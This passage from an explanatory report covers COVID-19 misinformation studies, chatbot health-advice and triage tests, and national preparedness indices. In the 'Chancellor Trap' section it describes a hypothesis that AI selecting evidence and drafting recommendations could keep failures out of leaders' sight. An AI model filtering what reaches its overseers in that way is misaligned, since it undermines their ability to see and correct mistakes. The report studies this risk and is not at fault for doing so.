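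Because Loomba and colleagues assigned people at random, the posts very probably caused the fall. But participants had to look at five posts in a row and then immediately answer questions about a vaccine that was not yet available. Heidi Larson, who led the study, acknowledged that it could not reproduce a real social media platform.

Other experiments found smaller effects. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which a single true or false item about vaccination made no significant difference to people's willingness to have a COVID-19 vaccine. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that the average effect of misinformation on intentions is small.

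A small effect is easy to miss. Suppose half of all people would accept a vaccine, and one post lowers that share by 1.5 percentage points. If researchers compare two groups of 1,000 people, chance alone will often produce a gap of two points or more, so they will usually fail to detect the post's effect. An effect of that size still matters if tens of millions of people see the post.

### What Facebook users saw

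Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) estimated the total effect in four stages, combining experiments with Facebook's records. VaccineNation summarises the stages.

1. They measured persuasion. In one experiment, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 vaccine claims that fact-checkers had debunked. A single false claim lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points on average. In another, 10,122 Americans saw headlines from 90 widely shared articles.
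2. They looked for what made a headline persuasive. The only quality that consistently predicted its effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. Once they accounted for this, whether the headline was false made no clear difference.
3. They used people's ratings and language software to predict the effect of all 13,206 popular links about the vaccine from the first three months of 2021.
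4. They weighted each prediction by the number of people who had seen the link.

The last stage amounts to this sum:

average change in intention = Σ(views of each link × effect of one view) / number of users

Links that fact-checkers had flagged received 8.7 million views on Facebook, which had about 233 million US users. If each view lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points, the flagged links would lower them by about 0.06 points per user, close to the published estimate of 0.05. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered intentions by 2.28 points per user, 46 times the published estimate for flagged links, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*.

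Flagged falsehoods were more persuasive per view, but they made up only 0.3 per cent of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that the story received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media probably read only the headline.

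Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that about 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated if nobody had seen the sceptical stories. A 2.3-point fall in the intention to get vaccinated among 233 million users is about 5.4 million people, so their estimate allows for many people not acting on their stated intentions. The estimate is still uncertain, because they tested only 130 of the headlines directly, equivalent to about 1 per cent of the links they analysed. Adding up the effects also assumes that the twentieth alarming headline affects someone as much as the first, which could make the total too high. The total could also be too low, because the data left out videos, photographs and posts without links.

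Facebook was already showing flagged posts to fewer people, so the low figure for flagged falsehoods is an estimate of the harm they did under moderation. It does not prove that removing or demoting them was pointless.

### From Twitter posts to deaths

In *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths*, Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2024) compared US counties between February and August 2021 to test whether exposure to antivaccine tweets affected vaccinations. They collected 26 million tweets about COVID-19 from users they could place in a county, and software classified 2.2 million of them as opposing vaccines. They then used retweets between counties to estimate each county's exposure to these tweets.

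The team then extended a standard epidemic model, which divides people into those who can catch a disease, those who have it and those who have recovered. Their version separates people who are willing to be vaccinated from people who are not, and willing people become unwilling at this rate:

γ = γₚ + γₑE

Here E is a county's exposure to anti-vaccine tweets over the previous eight days, γₑ is the effect of each unit of exposure, and γₚ covers every other reason for changing one's mind. If tweets had no effect, γₑ would be about zero. The estimate was 0.21, with a likely range of 0.16 to 0.26.

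On this model, anti-vaccine tweets led about 750,000 people to refuse vaccination. About 57 of every 100,000 unvaccinated Americans died of COVID-19 in those months, which implies about 430 deaths in this group. Vaccination would have prevented about 400 of these deaths, or roughly 94 per cent. This estimate excludes deaths among people they infected and deaths after early August, when the Delta wave was still growing.

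The same model estimates that 27 million Americans became unwilling to be vaccinated during those months, so anti-vaccine tweets account for less than 3 per cent of the change. Twitter was only one platform, but the comparison is a reason to doubt that social media caused most of the refusals.

### Other reasons people refused

Critics of the idea of an infodemic point out that a small minority of users see most of the false content. During the 2016 US election, 1 per cent of the Twitter users in one study accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to fake news sources. Before the pandemic, Americans seldom visited vaccine-sceptical web pages. Allen, Watts and Rand's data largely support this criticism for outright falsehoods. But they contradict it for misleading stories from ordinary newspapers, since more than a fifth of Facebook's US users saw the story about the doctor.

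Surveys can also report harm that didn't happen. In May 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveyed 502 adults, and about 4 per cent said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to prevent COVID-19. Leib Litman and colleagues repeated the survey with checks for careless or joking answers. Of the people who reported swallowing cleaning products, 80 to 90 per cent failed those checks, and the researchers found no good evidence that anyone had really done it. Careless answers are less of a problem for the randomised experiments, because they should be about equally common in both groups. But those experiments still relied on what people said they would do, whereas Bollenbacher and colleagues used vaccination records.

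Many people also distrusted vaccines or the government long before they saw any particular post. *Understanding COVID‐19 misinformation and vaccine hesitancy in context*, based on interviews in Bradford, England, found that people who felt more confused and mistrustful were less inclined to accept a vaccine. Political loyalty mattered too. Jacob Wallace and colleagues at Yale University compared deaths among registered voters in Ohio and Florida and found that, after vaccines became available to all adults, the excess death rate was 43 per cent higher among Republicans than among Democrats.

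Random assignment deals with part of this objection, because the groups in an experiment should start out equally distrustful. Bollenbacher and colleagues estimated each county's initial reluctance separately, and the effect disappeared when they shuffled the exposure data between counties. So the posts probably had some effect of their own. This evidence does not show that they mattered more than distrust or party affiliation, and the causes overlap, since politicians and partisan broadcasters also spread doubts about vaccines.

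Doubt did not always lead to refusal either. In a 2018 survey, one in three people in France disagreed that vaccines were safe, the highest share of any country. In July 2021 President Macron announced that people would need proof of vaccination, recovery or a negative test to enter cafés or board long-distance trains. More than 900,000 people booked vaccinations within about a day.

### Mistakes by authorities and platforms

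Health authorities added to the confusion. In February 2020 the US surgeon general told the public on Twitter to stop buying masks, saying they did not work for ordinary people, and five weeks later the CDC advised everyone to cover their faces. WHO posted in March 2020 that COVID-19 was "not airborne", but by the end of 2021 it accepted that the virus could spread through the air. Officials have to change their advice as evidence improves, but they stated the earlier advice with far more confidence than they should have. WHO (2020) itself said that delayed, unclear or inconsistent communication could damage trust.

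None of the exposure studies measured the effect of official mistakes, so they do not refute this criticism. Those mistakes also make misinformation harder to define. For example, people who correctly posted in March 2020 that the virus was airborne were contradicting WHO.

Platforms had to make such judgements quickly and for millions of posts. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that people had made the virus. It stopped in May, after President Biden ordered a new investigation of the virus's origin. Removing false claims about vaccines had more scientific support, but its effects were limited. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) compared activity after Facebook's policy began with projections from earlier trends. On anti-vaccine pages, the proportion of users' interactions that were shares was 21 per cent lower than projected,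 but it repeatedly returned to its old level. In anti-vaccine groups there was no significant change.

### What the same networks made possible

Fast, open communication also helped scientists respond. On 11 January 2020 the virologist Edward Holmes, working with a team in Shanghai, published the virus's genome on an open website and announced it on Twitter. Within two days, Moderna and US government scientists had settled on a vaccine design, and the first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March. On 22 January, Lauren Gardner and Ensheng Dong at Johns Hopkins University put online a map of reported cases that governments and newspapers around the world used for three years.

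Preprints sped up treatment as well. In June 2020, British researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Doctors could read the full results in a preprint six days later, nearly a month before a journal published them. Scientists posted more than 30,000 preprints about COVID-19 in the first ten months of the pandemic.

Some of these papers were wrong, and some were corrected much faster than others. On 31 January 2020, a preprint suggested that the virus had suspicious similarities to HIV. Scientists criticised it on social media, and its authors withdrew it within two days. A preprint that reported huge benefits from the drug ivermectin stayed online from November 2020 until July 2021, when Jack Lawrence, a student in London, found copied text and implausible data. By then, other researchers had included it in evidence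 reviews.

Open networks also let outsiders challenge officials. Scientists who study airborne particles argued publicly that WHO was underestimating how much the virus spread through the air, and 239 researchers supported an appeal to health authorities in July 2020. No study has weighed these benefits against the harm from misleading posts. The comparison would be difficult, because the lives saved by an earlier vaccine might far exceed the estimated deaths from anti-vaccine tweets.

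### How chatbots differ from feeds

By March 2026, about a third of US adults were using AI for health information or advice (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, 2026). George Washington University's *New Studies Raise Red Flags About Using AI Chatbots for Medical Advice* cites a survey suggesting that about 14 million Americans have skipped seeing a healthcare provider because of a chatbot's advice. In the next epidemic, many people will probably take their questions to a chatbot first.

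| | Social media feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Anyone with an account, including officials | A company's or government's model, which draws on other people's writing |
| Whether the answer is personal | Software chooses posts for each user, but many users see the same post | The model writes a new answer to each question |
| Whether researchers can observe it | Partly, though platforms have restricted access since the pandemic | Usually only the company can |
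| Who can correct it | Other users, fact-checkers and the platform | The user, or the company in later answers |

A chatbot gives people one answer instead of thousands, which helps if that answer relies on good sources. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did so better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse. But Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that six chatbots directed people to potentially misleading information from private clinics when asked about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. A business that wants customers may therefore influence the answer without the user realising it.

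Governments have also started to offer chatbots. The White House launched America.gov in September 2026, promising answers only from official sources. Gounder (2026), a doctor and epidemiologist, asked it 37 questions for *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* and found that it got some right and some wrong. Gounder also points out that its health answers cite agencies under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. A chatbot of this kind keeps out anonymous rumours but repeats its agencies' mistakes, so in March 2020 it would have told people that they did not need masks.

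By answering individual questions, chatbots could reduce the kind of harm that Allen, Watts and Rand measured. Someone who had seen the headline about the doctor could ask how many people had received the vaccine and how many had died. A good answer would supply the context that the headline left out, in the reader's language and at any hour. But DeVerna and colleagues warn that chatbots can strip out important qualifications and that their answers are less accurate in other languages than in English.

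The most worrying difference may be in what outside researchers can observe. The pandemic studies depended on Facebook's records of views and Twitter's public posts, and researchers have no comparable access to chatbot conversations. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned that he had used ChatGPT only after days of treatment, and they never saw what it had told him. In an epidemic, thousands of people could receive the same bad advice before anyone noticed a pattern.

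TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026) reports that doctors considered social media, not patients' use of chatbots, the biggest contributor to the rise in medical misinformation. They may be right, though their view may also partly reflect that they can see public posts but not their patients' private conversations with chatbots.

A company that learns of a mistake in its chatbot's answers can change what the chatbot tells everyone from then on, which no health agency could do with rumours on Facebook. But people who have already acted on the mistake may never find out about it. DeVerna and colleagues propose giving users a right to retrieve their conversations and having health authorities collect reports of harm, as they do for medicines. They also want independent researchers to have access to the systems, with protection for patients' privacy.

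### How well chatbots handle health questions

Several recent tests measured chatbots' performance. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 questions that tend to attract misinformation (HealthDay, 2026). Experts judged 49.6 per cent of the answers problematic, including 19.6 per cent that were highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. They sounded confident throughout and refused to answer only twice in 250 attempts. In another study, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10 per cent of fabricated medical claims and the least reliable accepted more than half. Companies have since updated many of these models.

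In an emergency, the most important question is often whether to seek care at once. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on 269 messages adapted from real medical conversations. The table shows results for five of the models when given no special instructions.

| Model | Urgent cases it failed to send to urgent care | Other cases it wrongly sent to urgent care |
|---|---|---|
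| Gemini Flash Lite | 5.9% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 2.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model | 86.3% | 1.8% |

Only 51 messages described urgent cases, so each one changes a figure in the first column by about two points. A length limit may also have cut off some models' answers before they reached their main advice. Even so, the models that missed fewer emergencies generally raised more false alarms.

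Both kinds of mistake matter in an epidemic, because hospitals may already be full. Suppose a million people describe their symptoms to a chatbot and 20,000 of them need urgent care. If the chatbot made errors at GPT-5.5's rates and everyone followed its advice, about 3,100 people who needed urgent care would not seek it, and about 179,000 people would seek it unnecessarily.

When a message contained too little information to choose a level of care, only 19 per cent of the models' answers gave requesting more information as the next step. A brief instruction to be safe and focus on what to do raised this to 33.5 per cent. A user who says only "I feel dizzy" may need emergency care or just something to eat, and a nurse would ask a few questions before recommending either.

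Chatbots did better when researchers gave them all the facts. For *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) wrote complete descriptions of psychiatric cases. The chatbots underestimated the urgency of only 5.5 per cent of emergencies, always by recommending help within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. In 97.1 per cent of all the cases they misjudged, they recommended care that was too urgent.

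In a published test, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, underestimated 51.6 per cent of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this figure came from four cases, each in 16 versions. The chatbot could not ask questions and had to answer with one of four letters. When the researchers gave six other models the basic versions of the same cases, the models underestimated the urgency 17 per cent of the time in the original format and 50 per cent of the time when they answered in their own words. But all the freely worded answers counted as failures advised the patient to get care the same day, and many listed the symptoms that would make it an emergency. The risk therefore depends on how patients understand such advice, which a test without patients cannot measure.

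Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 members of the public in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used their usual sources. Users often left out important details or overlooked the right suggestion. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may guide users better. A purpose-built AI symptom checker has shown better results. It reduced patients' uncertainty and helped them choose more appropriate care, according to a study summarised in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Xi, 2026).

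All these tests used illnesses that doctors already understood. Early in an epidemic, the right advice may change within weeks, and a model trained on older guidance may repeat it just as confidently, as DeVerna and colleagues warn. Web search helps only if the model can identify the current source. Researchers could test this by giving chatbots the documents available on successive dates in 2020 and asking, for example, about masks. A good chatbot would report the official advice, explain how weak the evidence for it was, and change its answer when the evidence changed.

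## Measuring a country's capacity to handle catastrophes

If AI is changing how well countries can contain catastrophes, governments need a way to measure that capacity before a disaster happens. A chatbot's score on health questions is a poor measure of how well a whole country would handle an epidemic. Public health has the most experience of trying to measure this kind of capacity. Two systems were already rating countries' preparedness for epidemics when COVID-19 arrived, so researchers could compare the ratings with what happened.

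### Two ways to rate preparedness

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security (GHS) Index in October 2019, working with the Economist Intelligence Unit. The index covers 195 countries and uses only public information. The 2019 scores were built in four stages.

1. Questions: analysts answered 140 questions about each country, such as whether it had published a plan for epidemics.
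2. Indicators: they combined the answers into 34 indicators, such as biosafety and laboratory systems. The 2021 edition has 37.
3. Categories: they grouped the indicators into six categories and scored each from 0 to 100. The categories are prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability, inequality and public confidence in government.
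4. Total: they took a weighted average of the six categories.

A panel of experts chose the weights for 2019. Detection and response each accounted for 19.2 per cent of the total, the health system for 16.7, prevention for 16.3, international norms for 15.8 and the risk environment for 12.8. The 2021 edition weights all six categories equally.

The United States came first in 2019 with 83.5 points, followed by the United Kingdom with 77.9 and the Netherlands with 75.6. The average was 40.2. New Zealand, which later kept COVID-19 out for long periods, came 35th with 54.0.

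WHO launched its voluntary Joint External Evaluation in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. A government first assesses itself, then a team of outside experts visits, and the two sides agree on a score from 1 to 5 for each of about 50 indicators. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 100 countries have taken part and over 60 have written national plans to fill the gaps they found. WHO designed the evaluation to help countries find and fill those gaps, not to rank countries, so any total score comes from people outside WHO who add up the indicator scores.

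In a Joint External Evaluation, visiting experts can inspect a laboratory that no public document describes, but they have to agree the scores with the government they are assessing. The GHS Index doesn't need the government's agreement, but it gives credit mostly for what a country has documented publicly. The two sets of scores are largely similar. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a correlation of 0.82 between them, where 1 would be a perfect match.

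### Did high scores mean fewer deaths?

Haider and colleagues also compared both sets of scores with deaths per million people in the first months of the pandemic. Countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths, with correlations of 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the WHO evaluation. Neither score predicted how quickly a country detected its first case. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) noted in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* that most published tests reached similarly discouraging results.

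Bollyky and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by adjusting estimates of infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021 for things a government cannot quickly change, such as season, altitude, income and the age of the population. They then tested 28 factors that policy might affect. Neither preparedness score had a meaningful relationship with infections or with the share of infected people who died.

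Trust was a better predictor of infections. Infections were lower in countries where more people trusted the government, and lower still where more people said that most others can be trusted. If these relationships were causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented 12.9 per cent of infections, and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented 40.3 per cent. Among upper-middle-income and high-income countries, those with more trust also vaccinated more of their people.

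Those percentages should be treated with caution. Trust had no relationship with the chance of dying once infected, and about 61 per cent of the variation in infections remained unexplained. Some of the trust surveys were taken as late as 2021, so governments may have gained trust by handling the pandemic well. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* avoids that problem by using surveys from 2002 to 2018, and still links higher trust to fewer deaths. But a 2023 review, *Covid-19: did higher trust societies fare better?*, describes a study in which infections peaked early in the most trusting countries as well as the least trusting, possibly because people who trust one another mix more freely.

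Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached a more favourable verdict on the index. They studied 183 countries and used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, because many countries recorded only a fraction of their COVID-19 deaths. To allow for age, they calculated this ratio for each country:

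mortality ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the US rate

Before the age adjustment, countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more deaths, though this could be due to chance. After the adjustment, the correlation was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths. Allowing for income, a score five points higher on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

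This result depends heavily on which estimates of excess deaths are used. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. When they switched to estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared, and only the risk environment category still predicted fewer deaths. The team was also not fully independent of the index. Some members worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, according to the GHS Index website, and two had written the report on the index's 2021 edition.

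Bollyky and colleagues took their death estimates from the same institute, so different estimates cannot be the main reason the two teams disagree. One possible reason is that Bollyky's team looked separately at catching the disease and dying from it. A modest benefit at each stage might be too small to detect on its own but show up in total deaths. The teams also disagree about state capacity. Government effectiveness had one of the strongest links to lower mortality in Ledesma's analysis but no significant link to either outcome in Bollyky's.

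Two newer studies suggest that the answer depends on which countries one compares. *The Global Health Security Index*, by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, summarises their 2025 analysis, which separated 47 islands from 142 other countries and territories. Outside the islands, higher scores in 2019 predicted fewer excess deaths, even after allowing for income and corruption. If one place had 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a similar place scoring 10 points higher would be expected to have about 73. On islands, the scores did not predict excess deaths. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 193 elsewhere.

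Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, followed 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Countries with higher scores on the index tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But rich countries had both higher scores and fewer deaths, and when rich and emerging economies were analyzed separately, the relationship was no longer significant in most years. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes any real effect harder to detect, and the sample left out most poor countries because they lack monthly death records. Still, the result weakens the case for using the index to compare countries of similar wealth.

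### Why the scores and the deaths did not match

Researchers have offered four main explanations, and the evidence for them differs.

**Bad outcome data.** A country with good laboratories and death registers records more of its deaths. Ledesma et al. (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, measured the effect of this by correcting the data one step at a time. For each 10 per cent increase in the GHS Index, the table gives the associated change in death rates 300 days after a country's first reported case.

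| Deaths counted | Change in death rate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | +3% | −7% to +14% |
| Corrected for under-reporting | −7% | −17% to +4% |
| Corrected for under-reporting and age | −10% | −19% to 0% |

The correlation between scores and death rates also depended on when it was measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in major EU countries and the United Kingdom it was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021.

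**Ageing populations.** COVID-19 killed mainly older people, and countries with high scores tend to be rich and have older populations. In Bollyky's analysis, age alone accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation in how deadly an infection was. Age and poor data together explain why early studies found a relationship with the wrong sign, but not why the corrected relationship is still weak.

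**Capacity that leaders did not use.** The United States had the highest score, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in Ledesma's 2023 study had lower mortality ratios. In 2019 it had scored 98.2 out of 100 for detection. In February 2020, the test kits that the CDC sent to state laboratories proved faulty, and federal rules delayed the use of tests that laboratories had made themselves. States also adopted conflicting policies, and officials gave mixed messages. These failures would have been hard to predict from a questionnaire about laboratories.

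Boyd and colleagues argue that the index should give much more attention to border control, which let many islands keep the virus out despite weak health systems. The index did include public confidence in government, but only as a small part of the risk environment, the category to which the experts gave the least weight in 2019. That category had the strongest relationship with survival in the studies by Ledesma, Boyd and Jang. Misinformation may also have worsened outcomes in some countries.

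The risk environment mostly describes whether a country is stable, competently governed and reasonably equal, and has little to do with disease. Those qualities would also help a country deal with a chemical spill or a cyberattack. Jang and colleagues therefore suggest reading the index as a marker of a country's broader capacity. That supports the idea that containment capacity is general, but it also means a minister who wants a better score may work on the wrong things.

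### How a total hides a missing step

Adding up a country's scores for the five steps of containment causes a further problem, because high scores on some steps can offset a disastrous weakness in another.

| | Detect | Agree | Make rules | Enforce | Respond | Average | Chance that all five work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 33% |
| Country B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 81 | 5% |

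Country B has the higher average score. But if each score is the percentage chance that a step works, and every step has to work, Country A is more than six times as likely to contain a hazard. Country B is excellent at detecting hazards, reaching agreement, and writing and enforcing rules, but it has almost nobody to respond when those rules fail.

Multiplying the scores can penalize a single weakness too heavily. Islands that closed their borders, for example, needed fewer hospital beds. No single formula will suit every hazard, so it is safer to publish the separate scores prominently and treat the total as a rough summary. This matters particularly for AI, because if AI greatly improved detection while officials lost the skill to respond without it, an average score could rise as the country became less safe.

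### Measuring resilience to AI

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) is the first attempt to adapt such ratings to AI. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues point out that AI companies test what their models can do but rarely examine the societies that will use them. A model that helps people hack computers is more dangerous in a country with poor cybersecurity. The framework sorts a country's characteristics into three groups, and the team tried it on Australia for two dangers, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks.

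| Group | Meaning | Example from Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make people more likely to suffer harm | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 across the mostly rich countries of the OECD |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding and recovering straight after a shock | Full marks from the GHS Index for real-time disease surveillance |
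| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce the danger over the longer term | Only 15 per cent of government bodies met required cybersecurity practices in 2024 |

Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate a total, which avoids the problem of Country B. But they had no baseline, so they could not say whether Australia's results were good enough. Rankings are a poor substitute for a baseline because a high rank can accompany a low score. Australia had the world's second-highest score for oversight of research that could be misused, at only 50 out of 100.

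Some of the evidence is also thin. The assessment uses the number of software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as a proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals. For one plan, it includes a grade of B− from "CLAUDE", apparently Anthropic's AI model. Many of the biological scores come straight from the GHS Index and share its weaknesses. Gandhi and colleagues describe their choice of indicators as only illustrative and call the framework a preliminary input to risk assessment.

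The framework treats AI mainly as a source of attacks and, in a few indicators, as a tool for defence. A larger gap for judging AI's effect on institutions is that it does not yet measure whether inspectors find more violations with AI or whether doctors and officials lose skills by relying on it. Gandhi and colleagues list over-reliance and loss of skills as subjects for future versions.

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to assess how companies affect everyone else's resilience. They focused on firms that supply AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. Of their 16 indicators, four concern vulnerability, such as how much an agent may do without approval; four concern coping, such as whether someone can quickly stop an agent; and eight concern adaptation, such as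 outside safety testing and public reporting of incidents.

As a trial, Simons and colleagues searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and sorted 142 relevant passages by indicator. Microsoft published the most where safety coincided with its products, such as verifying agents' identities and selling security tools. It published less about obligations to shut systems down, compensation for people harmed by agents, and disclosure of incidents. Simons and colleagues acknowledge that the method measures disclosure rather than practice, since a company may not publish everything it does or keep every promise it publishes. They propose checking whether companies that cover more of the indicators have fewer or less severe incidents in public databases.

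### When a clean record is misleading

That check would work only if incidents reached the databases. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that in efficient digital governments they may not. The name refers to imperial China, where the emperor made the final decisions but ministers and court officials controlled which documents reached him and drafted the replies. Niu thinks AI that selects evidence and writes recommendations could gain similar influence. Mistakes would then stay inside the administration, unknown to leaders and the public.

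To look for signs of this, Niu combined records from the AI Incident Database, which relies on public reports, with a United Nations score for online government services. The data cover ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The main model has this form:

chance of any recorded incident = country's usual level + yearly trend − 1.004 × previous year's online services score

A country was about 10 percentage points less likely to have any recorded AI incident that year when its UN score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.1 higher.

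The evidence is weak. The model uses only 80 observations, and these hold less information than they seem to because the UN updates its score only every two years. The result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than researchers usually accept. A second model gave a clearer result but used only six countries. In a third model, the score had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per person. Niu reads this as a sign that digital government affects whether failures surface at all, not how many there are. But if digital government were hiding many incidents, one might expect the number per person to fall too.

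The main limit, which Niu acknowledges, is that the data cannot distinguish a government that hides its failures from one that has fewer, because both produce the same clean record. Niu therefore calls the analysis a plausibility probe and does not claim that digital government is less safe. Niu cites Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as cases in which harm built up for years in highly digital countries. These cases show that this can happen, but Robodebt involved no machine learning, and two notorious failures cannot show how common the pattern is.

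COVID-19 data had the opposite bias. Countries with strong health systems looked worse than they were because they recorded more of their deaths. If Niu is right, countries with strong digital administrations record fewer of their AI failures, which makes them look better than they are. In both cases, the capacity being studied affects the data used to judge it, so researchers need outcomes recorded by someone other than the institutions they are studying.

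### What a usable measure would need

Exercises can reveal weaknesses that are not visible in documents. Between January and August 2019, the US health department simulated an influenza pandemic starting in China, in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. Agencies were unsure who was in charge, and states struggled to get supplies. The draft report is dated October 2019, the same month the GHS Index ranked the United States first. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found no significant relationship between deaths and the index's indicator for exercises, but that indicator mostly records whether a country has held an exercise or activated its plan, not how well its officials performed.

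A health ministry could measure AI's effect by running the same exercise with several similar teams and giving only some of them its AI tools. Comparing the teams' results would show how much the tools help. The ministry could then switch the tools off halfway through to see whether staff can still do the work, or have the tools return a plausible but false answer to see whether staff notice the error.

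Response times are harder to fake than plans. The "7-1-7" target, promoted by the health organisation Resolve to Save Lives, is for a country to detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one more and complete its first response within another seven. In 2023 Aaron Bochner and colleagues applied this target to 41 events in five countries and found that only 11 met all three parts. Responses to other hazards could be timed in the same way. The illegal CFC-11 took about five years to detect, and the response took about one. These times should be reported alongside the number of false alarms, because an agency could otherwise improve its times by acting on every alert.

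A measure also has to predict outcomes. Its makers should publish the scores before an event, name the outcome they expect the scores to predict, and test the prediction against several independent datasets, since Ledesma's result changed with the source of the death estimates. The measure should also predict better than national income does, because income figures are already available for free.

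Pandemics are too rare to test a country's capacity often, but local outbreaks, chemical leaks and cyberattacks happen every year. Regulators could compare how they handle these events before and after adopting an AI tool, ideally with different offices starting at randomly chosen times. Existing surveys of regulators mostly count who has AI and do not measure what it changes. The comparison requires records from before adoption, which are getting harder to collect as more officials use chatbots on their own initiative. Handling small events well would not guarantee success in a catastrophe, which can overwhelm every office at once, so agencies would still need exercises large enough to strain the whole system.

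## How a change in one institution spreads to the others

Regulators rely on scientists' findings, foreign governments rely on regulators' approvals, and emergency services rely on people to follow instructions. A calculation that treats the five steps of containment as independent leaves out these links, so it can underestimate how far one failure spreads. All these links have failed in recent years for reasons other than AI.

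In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study that linked hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, to higher death rates among COVID-19 patients. Within days, WHO paused its own trial of the drug. Outside scientists noticed that the study's data looked implausible, and Surgisphere, the small company that supplied the data, refused to let independent reviewers examine the full dataset. WHO restarted its trial on 3 June, and three of the study's four authors retracted it the next day.

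A regulator can lose the trust of regulators in other countries if its oversight is weak. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China and the European Union grounded the plane before the FAA did, and Europe's regulator then reviewed the redesigned version itself instead of relying on the FAA's findings.

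Distrust can also spread to people who did nothing wrong. In 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a fake vaccination campaign in its search for Osama bin Laden. The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann found that childhood vaccination rates then fell, especially in districts with strong support for Islamist parties.

AI could start a similar chain. If a language model invents a study and a regulator bases a rule on it, a court may strike down the rule, and people who hear about the mistake may ignore the regulator's next warning. There is no well-documented case in which an AI error in a scientific paper eventually led to a failed emergency response. Improvements can spread too, as when better measurements of CFC-11 led to tougher inspections in China.

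### Security patches and the outages of November 2026

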